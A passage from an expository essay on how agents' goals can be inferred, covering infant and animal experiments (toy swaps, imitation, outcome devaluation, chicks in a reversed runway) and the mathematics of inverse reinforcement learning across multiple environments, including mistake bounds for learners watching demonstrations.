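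Ashton's definition of direct intent has a similar limitation. A result can count as directly intended if the agent foresaw it and could have done something less likely to cause it. He defends this by pointing out that courts cannot read a defendant's mind, and that someone who aims a loaded gun at another person's head and fires can hardly deny wanting to harm them. But the passengers' deaths would also count as directly intended, because the owner could have gone shopping, which was less likely to kill them. The wear on Hills's tyres would count as well, since she could have stayed at home.

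Di Nucci raises a deeper worry, that reward and beliefs may not be enough to determine what somebody intends. Suppose Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber both want to weaken the enemy, and both believe that killing the children and destroying the munitions would each do so. Di Nucci asks what then makes their intentions different. Bratman answers that intentions are commitments to particular plans, which go beyond a person's desires and beliefs. A calculation from reward and dynamics leaves out such commitments, so it gives the same answer for both pilots if they have the same reward and beliefs.

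However, a list of intentions is less useful than a reward function for predicting behaviour in a new environment. Suppose the insurer starts to pay out for missing planes, so the owner can now get the same 100 by hiding the plane with nobody on board. The owner with k = −50 will hide it. The owner with k = 0.5 will still blow it up, since that is worth 100.5. The deaths were a side effect for both owners in the old environment. Neither owner's values have changed, but the first now avoids the deaths and the second acts to cause them.

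## Experiments on the goals of infants and animals

Infants and animals cannot answer Anscombe's "Why?", so psychologists have to study their goals by changing the setting and watching what they do. In most of these experiments, the experimenter leaves an action available, changes one of its effects or how much the subject values that effect, and observes whether the behavior changes too. Compagno's interference is a version of this method, though most of the experiments came decades before he named it.

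Psychologists have used the pattern to study both what infants infer about other people's goals and what animals want. When an infant watches an adult reach for a toy, the infant is the learner, and its reactions are evidence of what it infers about the adult. The adult is following a script, so the adult's real wishes don't matter. When a rat presses a lever for food, the rat is the demonstrator and the psychologist is the learner, trying to infer what the rat wants.

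### The toy swap

Suppose an infant watches a person repeatedly reach for a bear on the left and ignore a ball on the right. These reaches alone don't show whether the person's goal is to get the bear or to reach left, because the two always occur together. In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward separated them by swapping the toys. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) describes how infants of 6 and 9 months then looked longer when the person reached to the old place for the ball than when she reached to the new place for the bear. If infants look longer at what they did not expect, as researchers usually assume, these infants had associated the reach with the toy rather than the path.

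*Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* includes a replication in which 24 infants looked for 9.57 seconds on average when the agent went to a new toy by the old path, and for 7.30 seconds when it went to the old toy by a new path. Nineteen of the 24 looked longer at the new toy. However, the paper reports different results for looking time and predictive gaze, which is where infants look before an action is complete. What an infant seems to have inferred therefore depends partly on how the experimenter measures it.

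Woodward also ruled out some simpler explanations. Anything that touches a toy might draw attention to it, so she had an inanimate object about the size of an arm touch the toy instead of a hand. Nine-month-olds who saw this did not look longer when the object went to the new toy. Six-month-olds didn't either, even when the object had finger-like parts that closed around the toy. Another experiment ruled out the possibility that infants were reacting to a hand hiding part of what it grasps. Five-month-olds showed the same pattern as older infants, but more weakly.

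The swap can't show whether the person wants the bear or is avoiding the ball, because both toys are still there. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) note that researchers have usually assumed that infants see such a choice as approach. Replacing one toy at a time could distinguish the two. If a duck replaces the ball, a person who wants the bear will still choose it, but a person who was only avoiding the ball has no reason to prefer the bear to the duck. If the duck replaces the bear, the person avoiding the ball will reliably choose the duck. Spaepen and Spelke (2007), in *Will any doll do?*, ran six experiments on a different question, whether 12-month-olds take a reach to be for one particular toy or for any toy of the same kind.

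Infants also need some consistency before they infer a goal. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) describes an experiment in which Duh and Wang showed 14-month-olds a person who switched between two objects. The infants inferred a goal if the person's first three actions were all on the same object, but not if those actions were split between the two.

Infants also seem to distinguish an agent's goals from its means. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) describe experiments in which infants of 6 to 12 months watched an agent go around or over an obstacle to reach a target. After the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants looked longer when the agent repeated the detour than when it went straight to the target. They had already seen the detour, so novelty alone would have made them look longer at the straight path. The infants apparently took the detour to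 be only a way of reaching the target, which had no value to the agent once a shorter path was open.

### The head touch

In a 1988 experiment, Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a light-box with her forehead. A week later, two-thirds of the infants did the same. This is odd if infants expect people to take the easiest route to a goal, since pressing the box by hand is much easier.

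In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001) suggested that the infants had noticed that the adult's hands were free and inferred that using her head might have some advantage. To test this, they added a condition in which the adult pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. In their results, published in *Nature* in 2002, 9 of the 13 infants who saw the adult with her hands free copied the head touch (69%), compared with 3 of the 14 who saw her with her hands occupied (21%). The infants who didn't copy it used only their hands, as if they had concluded that the adult used her head because she had no choice.

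On this interpretation, the infants applied something like a deletion test to the adult's circumstances, copying the movement only if they judged that she would still have used her head with her hands free.

Paulus, Hunnius and colleagues proposed a less demanding explanation in 2011, which doesn't require infants to judge the adult's reasons. In the first stage of their two-stage model, seeing a movement that the infant can make activates its own motor programme for that movement (motor resonance). In the second, the infant links the movement to an interesting effect, here the light, and repeats it to get the effect. Infants need their hands for support when they lean forward. When the adult's hands were free, she placed them on the table, so the infants could match her movement to one of their own. They could not do so when she was clutching a blanket.

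Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) replied to this proposal in a commentary, *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*. But the result that both explanations have the most trouble accounting for came from a replication in Leipzig, described in the Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking*. The researchers suspected that the blanket had distracted the infants, so they let them get used to it for five minutes before the demonstration. Copying in the blanket condition then rose to around 70%, about the same as with free hands. Moritz Daum, who led the group, argued that if the infants were reasoning about the adult's constraints, a longer look at the blanket should, if anything, have reduced copying. The result is also a problem for motor resonance, because the adult's hands were still holding the blanket and not supporting her.

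The blanket was meant to change only the adult's reason for using her head, but it also gave the infants something new to look at. Similarly, GPT-4's refusal to translate was hard to interpret because the added sentence changed more than the outcome being tested. Daum concluded that rational thinking does not explain selective imitation at this age. That seems right for the head touch, but infants may still be able to reason about constraints, as the detour experiments suggest.

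Copying is also a less direct measure of inference than looking time. An infant who doesn't copy the head touch may have judged it unnecessary, but may also have missed it, found it too hard or preferred to use its hands.

### Making the food unpleasant

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food might press because it expects the food and wants it. But it would also press if past rewards had only trained it to press whenever it sees the lever, without expecting food.

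Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two explanations by changing the value of the food. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. Then, by pairing a food with illness, they taught one group to dislike the food from the lever and a control group to dislike the other food. Finally, they let both groups press the lever without delivering any food, which is called an extinction test. The rats that had learned to dislike the food from the lever pressed less than the control group.

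The design rules out several other explanations:

- The rats could not have discovered during the test that the lever now produced something unpleasant, because it produced nothing. They must have combined what they had learned about the lever with their new dislike of the food.
- A general loss of appetite would have affected both groups, since both had acquired an aversion to a food.
- A weaker aversion in the control group could have produced the same difference, but later tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong.
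- In one experiment the rats had met the two foods on separate days, and in a second the foods alternated within each session. The result was the same.

This procedure, called outcome devaluation, changes the rat's reward function, whereas blocking an effect changes only the environment. As far as the rat knows, the lever works as before. The psychologist can still learn from the procedure because they know which reward they have lowered. An inverse reinforcement learner that assumed the reward function was fixed would misinterpret the change in the rat's behaviour.

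The rat also has to know that the value has changed. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that making rats less hungry did not detectably alter their pressing in an extinction test unless they had already eaten the pellets while less hungry. Similarly, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) report in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that a switch from hunger to thirst affects how rats work for sugar solution only if they have already consumed both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't give the rats this experience could wrongly conclude that they weren't pressing for the outcome.

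### When the action outlives its purpose

Rats that have pressed a lever for food for long enough may keep pressing after the food has lost its value, which psychologists call a habit. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) describes the usual finding that rats respond to changes in the value of a reward after limited training but not after extended training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area of the prefrontal cortex were insensitive to the food's value even after limited training.

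In 1985 Dickinson argued that a rat's pressing becomes a habit when the rat no longer experiences what happens if it presses more or less, regardless of how many times it has pressed. This happens to well-trained rats because they press at a steady rate and food arrives at a steady rate. In support, he noted that rats also form habits after limited training if the rate of pressing has little effect on the rate of reward. If he is right, a setting that never varies prevents an observer from telling what the rat is pressing for, and also gradually turns the pressing into a habit that no longer aims at a goal.

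The effect of long training is less dependable than textbooks suggest. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less when they were given alcohol beforehand. Over time, some rats became more sensitive to the change in value and others less.

The evidence for people is weaker still. Tricomi and colleagues found that people with three days of training kept pressing a key for a food they had just eaten their fill of, while people with one day of training cut back. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, list three later studies that failed to replicate this. They suspected that some people kept pressing because they still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later, so their own experiment used money and devalued one of the two rewards by turning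 it into a loss. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habit-like pressing than one day, and most students responded to the change. Those who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about it. The team also reanalysed data from two of the earlier studies and found that habit-like pressing there also depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

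Persistence after a devaluation therefore has at least two explanations. The person may have stopped acting for the reward, or the reward may not have lost its value for them. A group's average rating of a food won't distinguish these, because the average can fall a long way while some members still like the food.

### Chicks in the looking-glass

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, changed what an animal had to do to get food instead of changing the food's value. He put hungry chicks in a straight runway with a food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick. For half of the 40 chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could catch it by walking further than usual. For the other half, it moved twice as far as they did.

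Suppose the cup starts 10 cm ahead of the chick and moves twice as far as the chick in the same direction. If the chick walks 4 cm towards the cup, the cup moves 8 cm away, and the gap grows to 14 cm. If the chick walks 4 cm away from the cup, the cup follows by 8 cm, and the gap shrinks to 6 cm. The cup catches up with the chick once the chick has walked 10 cm away.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food in each trial. For half the chicks in each group, only the cup moved, and for the other half, everything the chick could see moved with it.

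| Distance the cup moved | What moved | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Half as far as the chick | Only the cup | 99% |
| Half as far as the chick | Everything in view | 94% |
| Twice as far as the chick | Only the cup | 35% |
| Twice as far as the chick | Everything in view | 22% |

The chicks failed when they had to walk away from the food, and the control groups show that the cup's movement was not the difficulty. Many chicks chased the food down the runway again and again. Half of the chicks in the worst group never managed four successes in a row, even from the nearest starting point, 7.6 cm from the cup.

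A few chicks did better. Chick No. 3, in the same group, succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials. It faced the side wall and sidestepped until it saw a piece of glitter tape above the cup, then lowered its head to eat. If it lowered its head in the wrong place, it chased the cup away like the others. When only the cup moved, most chicks learned to walk to the tape that marked the meeting point, but later they began turning towards the food too early and got worse.

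Hershberger concluded that chicks select what to approach and that their leg movements follow automatically. Heyes and Dickinson argue that an animal acts intentionally only if it acts on a belief about what the action brings about. To them, the chicks don't seem to have such a belief, because they kept running at the food even though this drove it away. Allen and Bekoff objected that the chicks did reach the food in about 30% of trials, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works.

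Heyes and Dickinson reply with data from a pigeon that received food after a visual signal only if it didn't peck at the signal. The pigeon pecked, lost the food and eventually stopped pecking. The signal then led to food again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Getting food by not pecking restarted the pecking, which is hard to explain if the pigeon believed that pecking brings food. The argument is stronger for the pigeon than for the chicks, because Hershberger attributes the decline among his more successful chicks to a conflict between approaching the tape and approaching the cup.

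Whichever account is right, the chicks wanted the food. When Hershberger switched off the mechanism on the last day, every group reached the cup in at least 96% of trials. A learner who had seen only the reversed runway and assumed that the chicks understood the mechanism would have inferred that most of them were trying to keep the food away.

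## How many tasks a learner must watch

In most of the rat experiments, the psychologist changed the setting once and saw whether the rats pressed less. One such result can show whether an effect matters to a demonstrator. Finding out how much it matters takes more settings, because each choice shows only that the value lies above or below some threshold. The number of extra settings depends mainly on who picks the thresholds and how much of the demonstrator's behaviour the learner sees each time.

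### Searching for the courier's w

In the courier example, the parcel is worth 40, the walk takes 10 steps with a penalty of 1 per step, and crossing the flowerbed has a weight w between −16 and +16. The true value of w is −5.5, but the learner doesn't know this.

The learner can test any whole-number threshold for w by redrawing the map. For a threshold below zero, they add a path around the flowerbed that is longer by that many steps. If the detour adds 8 steps, for example, the courier takes it only if w is below −8. For a threshold above zero, they move the flowerbed that many steps off the route, so only a courier who likes trampling flowers enough will go there. To test zero, they provide two paths of equal length, one of which crosses the bed.

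The fastest way to use these tests is bisection, which means always testing the middle of the remaining range.

| Extra steps to go around | Value of walking through | Value of going around | The courier's choice | Remaining range for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.5 | 30 | around | −16 to 0 |
| 8 | 24.5 | 22 | through | −8 to 0 |
| 4 | 24.5 | 26 | around | −8 to −4 |
| 6 | 24.5 | 24 | through | −6 to −4 |
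| 5 | 24.5 | 25 | around | −6 to −5 |

Five environments narrow the range from a width of 32 to a width of 1. The learner now knows that the courier would walk 5 extra steps to spare the tulips, but not 6. With two routes per map, no plan can guarantee this precision in fewer than five tests, because four choices have only 16 possible outcomes, too few to distinguish 32 intervals. A learner who had to draw all the maps in advance would need 31, one for each whole number from −15 to 15.

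The parcel's value does not affect the search, because both routes end at the customer's door and the 40 cancels out of every comparison. The learner needs to know only the penalty for each step and that the parcel is worth enough for the courier to set out.

Each further halving takes one more environment, so ten would narrow the range to 1/32. Steps come in whole numbers, but the learner can use chance to produce fractional averages. Suppose the 5-step detour has a gate that is shut one day in four, adding a sixth step on those days, and the courier has to choose a route before seeing the gate. The detour then takes 5.25 steps on average. This works as long as the courier cares only about the average.

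### A learner who can build any environment

Amin and Singh extend this search from one flowerbed to every state in an environment. Their learner, which they call an omnipotent experimenter, must keep the same d states but can choose where every action leads. It sees the demonstrator's whole policy in each environment. Behaviour can't reveal the reward's units or zero point, so the learner reports rewards on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The goal is to estimate every state's reward to within a small error ε.

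The first stage finds the best and worst states. The learner pairs up the states and builds an environment in which the demonstrator can only stay in a state or move to its partner. A demonstrator who stays in the shed when they could move to the lawn values the shed at least as much as the lawn. Each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state, as in a knockout tournament, so 64 states take six environments. A second tournament finds the worst state.

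In the second stage, the learner makes the best and worst states impossible to leave. In every other state, the demonstrator chooses between staying for good and taking a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. The gamble is worth p on the scale, so the demonstrator takes it if p is higher than the state's own reward and stays if p is lower. Economists have long measured utilities with gambles like this, usually by asking people what they would choose. The learner instead watches what the demonstrator chooses, and finds each state's reward by bisection on p.

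For example, suppose a gardener's rewards are 12 for sitting on the bench, 0 for standing on the path, −5 for standing in the flowerbed and −8 for standing in the nettles. The best state (the bench) and the worst (the nettles) are 20 points apart, so on the scale from 0 to 1, the path is at 0.4 and the flowerbed is at 0.15.

| Environment | Chance of the bench, offered on the path | Choice on the path | Chance of the bench, offered in the flowerbed | Choice in the flowerbed |
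|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | gambles | 0.5 | gambles |
| 2 | 0.25 | stays | 0.25 | gambles |
| 3 | 0.375 | stays | 0.125 | stays |
| 4 | 0.4375 | gambles | 0.1875 | gambles |

After four environments, the learner knows that the path's value is between 0.375 and 0.4375 and the flowerbed's is between 0.125 and 0.1875. Comparing the two shows whether the gardener dislikes being in the flowerbed. The flowerbed's value alone doesn't, because 0 on this scale means only "the worst state". Standing among the flowers is worse for the gardener than standing on the plain path, by between 0.19 and 0.31 of the difference in value between the nettles and the bench.

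Each tournament takes about log₂ d environments and the gambles take about log₂(1/ε), so the total grows logarithmically, as O(log(d/ε)). In a maze of 100 squares, with an error of at most 1/128, the learner needs seven environments to find the best square, seven to find the worst and seven for the gambles. Doubling the number of squares adds two environments, one for each tournament.

The total is so small because each environment tests all the states at once. A policy includes an action for every state, so a learner who sees the whole policy gets 98 answers from each round of gambles in the maze. The design also ensures that no square under test leads to another, so the choice in each depends only on that square's reward and on the two ends of the scale. If the gamble on the path could land the gardener in the flowerbed, the choice on the path would depend on two unknown rewards, and the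 learner couldn't read it as a simple threshold.

A learner who sees only single trajectories loses most of this advantage, because one run from one starting square shows only one choice. Observing the gambles in the maze would take 98 × 7 = 686 runs, and finding the best and worst squares would take another 148. These counts also assume that the learner can choose where the demonstrator starts. Otherwise, some squares may never come up.

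Amin and Singh show that a learner who can change the dynamics freely (an "omnipotent experimenter") can remove all the experimental ambiguity that a single environment leaves. They don't expect anyone to have this much control over a demonstrator's surroundings, and they also give a greedy rule for a learner with a limited set of environments.

### Varying the stakes

A learner can also keep the map fixed and change the demonstrator's reward. Amin and colleagues split this reward into two parts. One part, θ, is the same in every task and covers a person's general concerns, such as safety, manners or health. The other part, R, is specific to the task, and the learner knows it. In each task, the person maximises θ + R. In their example of parking a car, R rewards getting into the space, while θ includes not boxing in the neighbours. A person's attitudes to side effects therefore belong to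 θ.

For the courier, the learner could provide two paths of equal length, one across the flowerbed, and offer a fee for crossing. The courier crosses if the fee plus w is above zero. Fees of 0, 8, 4, 6 and 5 produce the same five answers as the detours did, with the courier refusing 5 and accepting 6. The learner can offer 5.25 next without needing a gate.

Amin and colleagues prove that a learner who can set R in this way needs only O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations to find θ in every state. Their proof uses a single environment. It sets θ and R to 0 in one reference state, which is harmless because adding a constant to every state changes nothing, and assumes that θ lies between −1 and 1 in every other state.

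1. From each of the other states, the demonstrator can either stay there forever or move to the reference state and stay there forever. The starting state is random.
2. Staying in state s earns θ(s) + R(s) at every step, and leaving earns 0. The demonstrator therefore stays if θ(s) is above −R(s) and leaves if it is below.
3. The learner sets −R(s) to the midpoint of the range in which θ(s) might still lie. The demonstrator's choice shows which half of the range contains it.
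4. The learner does this for every state at once. After n demonstrations, each range has width 2/2ⁿ, so its midpoint is within 1/2ⁿ of θ(s).

Reducing the error to at most 0.01 takes seven demonstrations, whether there are ten states or a million. The number of states doesn't matter because the learner no longer needs the tournaments. They served only to find a best and a worst state to measure the others against, and the known task reward already provides a measure.

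Which method is better depends on what the learner can trust. With detours, the learner has to know how much the courier dislikes each step. With fees, the learner has to assume that the courier values money at a fixed rate and that the offer doesn't alter w. That second assumption could easily fail. A courier who is paid to walk across a flowerbed may conclude that nobody wants the flowers and stop caring about them. A fee also can't create a route, so it separates the flowerbed from the parcel only if the town already has a way to deliver the parcel without crossing the flowerbed.

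### When nobody chooses the tasks

An assistant or a household robot usually has to handle tasks in whatever order they arrive, so Amin and colleagues study a second protocol that allows any order, including the worst possible one. For each task, the learner proposes a policy. If the policy is worse than the best one by more than ε, measured by the person's own reward, the person is surprised. This counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates what they would have done. Otherwise they accept the proposal and the learner sees no demonstration. The person only has to notice that something is wrong, not measure how wrong it is. Amin and colleagues argue that a flaw the person fails to notice shouldn't count as a mistake.

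Their learner uses the ellipsoid algorithm, which comes from linear programming. An ellipsoid is a ball stretched or squashed along some directions.

1. The learner starts with an ellipsoid that contains every θ it considers possible.
2. When a task arrives, it proposes the policy that would be best if θ were at the ellipsoid's centre, c.
3. If the person accepts the proposal, the learner changes nothing.
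4. If the person demonstrates a better policy, the learner cuts the ellipsoid in half through c and keeps the half that fits the demonstration.
5. It encloses this half in the smallest ellipsoid that will hold it, and waits for the next task.

To see why the cut in step 4 is safe, describe each policy by a list x giving the discounted share of time it spends in each state. The value of the policy is then (θ + R)·x, which means multiplying each state's reward by its share of time and adding up. Let x be the learner's policy and x* the demonstrated one. Since the person was surprised, (θ + R)·(x* − x) is more than ε. Since the learner preferred x when it acted as if θ were c, (c + R)·(x* − x) is at most 0. Subtracting the second from the first gives

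(θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε.

The task reward R cancels out, leaving θ as the only unknown, so the learner can tell which side of the cut θ is on.

With only one unknown, the ellipsoid is an interval and each cut halves it. Suppose a delivery robot is learning to choose routes as the courier would, with w = −5.5 and a tolerance of 1. It starts with the range −16 to 16, centred on 0.

- The first job has a 3-step detour. The robot proposes the flowerbed, which is worse for the courier by 2.5. The courier shows it the detour, and the range becomes −16 to 0.
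- The second has a 7-step detour. With the centre now at −8, the robot proposes going around, which is worse by 1.5. The courier walks through the bed, and the range becomes −8 to 0.
- The third has a 12-step detour. With the centre at −4, the robot proposes the flowerbed, which is right.
- The fourth has a 5-step detour. The robot proposes the flowerbed again, and the courier lets it pass because the difference is only 0.5.

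The algorithm doesn't use everything the robot observes. After the first job, the robot could have concluded that w is below −4, because the detour carried a penalty of 3 and the proposal was worse than the detour by more than 1. But the algorithm only records that w is below 0.

### Counting the mistakes

The bound on mistakes comes from comparing how fast the ellipsoid shrinks with how small it can get. If d is the number of unknown rewards, steps 4 and 5 together multiply the ellipsoid's volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), a standard result in linear programming. Each mistake therefore leaves at most 85% of the volume with two unknown rewards and at most 96% with ten.

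The ellipsoid can't shrink forever, because no cut removes a candidate that is within ε/2 of θ in every state. If a cut removes a candidate θ′, then (θ′ − c)·(x* − x) is negative, so (θ − θ′)·(x* − x) is more than ε. The shares of time in each list add up to at most 1, so this product is at most twice the largest difference between θ and θ′ in any state. That difference must therefore be more than ε/2. It follows that the ellipsoid always has at least the volume of a ball of radius ε/4. It starts as a ball of radius √d, so the number of mistakes is at most

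2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε),

which is O(d² log(d/ε)). With ten unknown rewards and a tolerance of 0.1, the learner makes at most 1,064 mistakes, however many tasks arrive and however many policies each one allows. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 raises the bound to 1,571, while doubling the number of unknowns to 20 roughly quadruples it.

Replacing the half-ellipsoid with a larger ellipsoid lets back in some candidates that the learner had just excluded, but working with the exact set of remaining candidates can fail badly. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) studies a closely related problem in which the learner sees the expert's choice after every task but never hears whether its own proposal was good enough. It shows that if the learner follows the natural rule of acting on the axis of the narrowest cone that contains all the remaining candidates, it can incur a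 substantial loss on every task while learning almost nothing. Enclosing the candidates in a smooth shape prevents this, because any task that causes a large loss then also removes a good part of the shape.

The bound also assumes that a demonstration shows the whole of x*, which a person can't do in one attempt. In a more realistic version by Amin and colleagues, the learner acts, and the person steps in when it takes an action worse than the best one by more than ε. The person then continues from that state, because a fresh run might never reach it. A single run also depends on luck, so the learner averages a batch of runs before each cut. The bound on mistakes then grows roughly as d²/ε². Reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this bound by about 100, instead of adding about 500 mistakes as before.

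### How few mistakes are possible

Amin and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d log(1/ε). In their argument, an opponent sets the tasks, and each task offers the learner a single state or nothing. The opponent chooses R so that, given everything the learner has seen, θ + R is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the learner is wrong about half the time whatever it does. After the opponent has gone through all d states, the learner knows each reward twice as precisely. The opponent then adjusts R to the new midpoints and starts again.

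Whether the learner or an opponent picks the tasks, the learner has to find about log(1/ε) yes-or-no answers for each of d states. A learner that picks its own tasks needs far fewer demonstrations because it can design a task so that one demonstration gives d answers. An opponent picks tasks so that each demonstration gives only one.

Other methods come much closer to this lower limit than the ellipsoid algorithm does. One acts on the centre of gravity of the remaining candidates, without rounding them to an ellipsoid. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) uses centres of gravity for a map service that learns which routes a user prefers. It relies on Grünbaum's theorem, which implies that any cut through the centre of gravity removes at least 37% of the volume, whatever the number of dimensions. This removes one of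 the two factors of d from the bound. However, centres of gravity are slow to calculate in many dimensions.

Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, takes a vote among candidate reward functions instead. With a single tolerance of 0.01, the method works like this:

1. The learner lists candidate reward functions so finely spaced that one of them is almost exactly right, and gives them equal weight.
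2. Each candidate counts a policy as acceptable if, by that candidate's rewards, it is within 0.005 of the best. The learner proposes the policy that candidates with the most total weight count as acceptable.
3. After a demonstration, the learner deletes every candidate by which the demonstrated policy is unacceptable. It doubles the weight of those by which the demonstrated policy is acceptable and its own proposal was not.

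The learner's proposal had at least as much support as the demonstrated policy, so the learner deletes at least as much weight as it doubles, and the total weight never rises. The learner never deletes the almost-right candidate, and doubles its weight at every mistake. If there are N candidates, the learner can make at most log₂ N mistakes, because one more would push that candidate's weight above the total. The full method runs the vote at many tolerances together, which also limits the sum of all losses. It works for rewards that aren't simple weighted sums, including those a neural network calculates.

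The guarantees for ten unknown rewards between −1 and 1, with a tolerance of 0.01, are as follows.

| Method | Number of mistakes |
|---|---|
| Ellipsoid algorithm | at most 1,571 |
| Centre of gravity | at most 130 |
| Vote with one tolerance | at most 86 |
| Any method, against the worst tasks | at least 12 on average |

The vote is impractical at this size because it needs 400 possible values for each reward, or about 10²⁶ candidates in total. It also doesn't estimate θ, since the winning policy might not be the best one under any single candidate.

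Counting mistakes treats a loss slightly above ε the same as a very large one. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, add up the losses instead. They describe a resident on a hospital ward who proposes a treatment for each patient and then sees which one the attending physician chose. The attending weighs d attributes of each treatment, such as its cost and side effects, but never explains the weights. If the weights and the treatments are both vectors of length at most 1, the resident can keep the total loss below 13√d, however many patients arrive. With ten attributes, this limit is about 41, and a single bad proposal can add as much as 2 to the total. No resident can guarantee a total below √d. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, had reached the same √d rate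 a month earlier, but with a far larger constant and no guarantee that the calculation would finish in a reasonable time.

The robot can keep making errors even if its total loss is finite. If the courier's detours came ever closer to 5.5 steps, the robot could go on choosing the wrong side forever, with smaller and smaller losses. In *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, Kitaoka (2026) proves that wrong choices of any size eventually stop if every option is described by whole numbers within fixed limits and there is always a single best option. The courier's town meets these conditions as long as every path is a whole number of steps, because the correct route is then always better by a clear margin.

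### Why few mistakes don't reveal θ

After its second mistake, the delivery robot had the range −8 to 0 for w and acted as if w were −4. If every later detour is a whole number of steps, and the robot goes around when there is a tie, it never makes another mistake. But its estimate of w is still off by 1.5, and its range is eight times as wide as the one the learner found by bisection with five maps. If someone then builds a detour that averages 4.25 steps, the robot walks through the flowerbed, which surprises the courier.

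Amin and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the learner faces the same task every day. It makes at most one mistake, then copies the demonstration and performs perfectly, but it knows no more about θ than a learner that has watched a single environment. A bound on the number of mistakes also doesn't determine when the last one will happen. Gollapudi and colleagues similarly note that with most older methods of this kind, one nearly correct answer doesn't guarantee that later answers will be nearly correct.

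In Gupta and colleagues' result, a learner can perform well without any guarantee that it has learned the expert's weights. The learner acts on an explicit estimate of those weights, and its total loss is as low as possible up to a constant factor. But the theorem only guarantees that the estimate stays within about 1.46 times the largest possible length of the weights. This is a weaker guarantee than the learner had before it saw anything, when its estimate was zero and therefore within 1 times that length.

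Amin and colleagues prove that once no possible task could surprise the person, the ellipsoid's centre, c, is within ε of θ in every state, so the learner knows θ to that accuracy. Suppose instead that c differed from θ by more than ε in some state. In a task with R = −c, the learner would estimate that every policy is worth exactly 0, so it could choose any of them. Given a choice between that state and nothing, it might choose whichever is worse for the person by more than ε, which would be another mistake. For the robot, this task is a fee of 4 for crossing the flowerbed when both paths are equally long. The robot would estimate that the two paths are equally good, but the courier would lose 1.5 by crossing.

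A learner can't make this happen when others choose the tasks, and it can't tell when no more mistakes are possible. If it can set R, it can keep choosing tasks with R = −c, even in an environment it can't change. Amin and colleagues show that this identifies θ if the environment's options are varied enough. They measure variety by the smallest singular value of the table of options after subtracting the average option. With K options, the error in each unknown is at most ε√((K − 1)/2) divided by this singular value, after O(d² log(d/ε)) tasks.

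In the courier's original town, the score is 0 because delivery and trampling always happen together. Adding a path around the flowerbed lets the courier deliver without trampling. The score then rises to 0.29, if each effect counts as ½ to meet the paper's limit on the size of the numbers, and the learner can find both values to within about 3.5ε.

More data can't make up for a lack of variety. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments that differ in what they teach. A learner taught in the first recovers a reward that works in both, but a learner taught only in the second can fail in the first even with unlimited feedback from the second.

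## How different two environments must be

A perfectly rational courier's choices reveal only which route is better, so a learner needs five maps to find w, the courier's value for crossing the flowerbed, to within one step. If the courier is entropy-regularised, the learner can also infer how much better that route is from how often the courier chooses it, so two environments can be enough.

Suppose the learner knows that each step has a value of −1 and that the courier's noisiness, λ, is 10, but doesn't know the value of the parcel, x, or of crossing the flowerbed, w. In the original town, the ten-step path crosses the flowerbed, and the courier sets out 11.6 times for every time they stay at the depot. Multiplying the logarithm of these odds by λ gives the value of the walk, so x + w − 10 = 24.5. In a second town, the ten-step path avoids the flowerbed and the odds are 20.1 to 1, so x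 − 10 = 30. The parcel is therefore worth 40, and w is −5.5.

A perfect courier would set out every time in both towns, so the learner could infer only that x and x + w are both at least 10. An imperfect courier's choice frequencies would instead give an equation for each town, and two independent equations are enough to find the two unknowns.

### Comparing two policies

The same subtraction works for whole policies. In a single environment, as Cao and colleagues showed, the learner can pick any value function v and find a reward that fits the observed policy π. If someone with the same reward then acts in a second environment, that reward must fit the second policy too. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives

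λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ × (the average of v₁ over the next state) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ × (the average of v₂ over the next state).

There is one such equation for every action in every state. The only unknowns are v₁ and v₂, which each have one value per state. With ten states and five actions, the learner has 50 equations for 20 unknowns.

Having more equations than unknowns doesn't help if the equations repeat each other, as they do when the two environments are the same. Cao and colleagues therefore define a condition on pairs of environments. Take any two functions w₁ and w₂ that satisfy

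w₁(s) − γ₁ × (the average of w₁ over the next state) = w₂(s) − γ₂ × (the average of w₂ over the next state)

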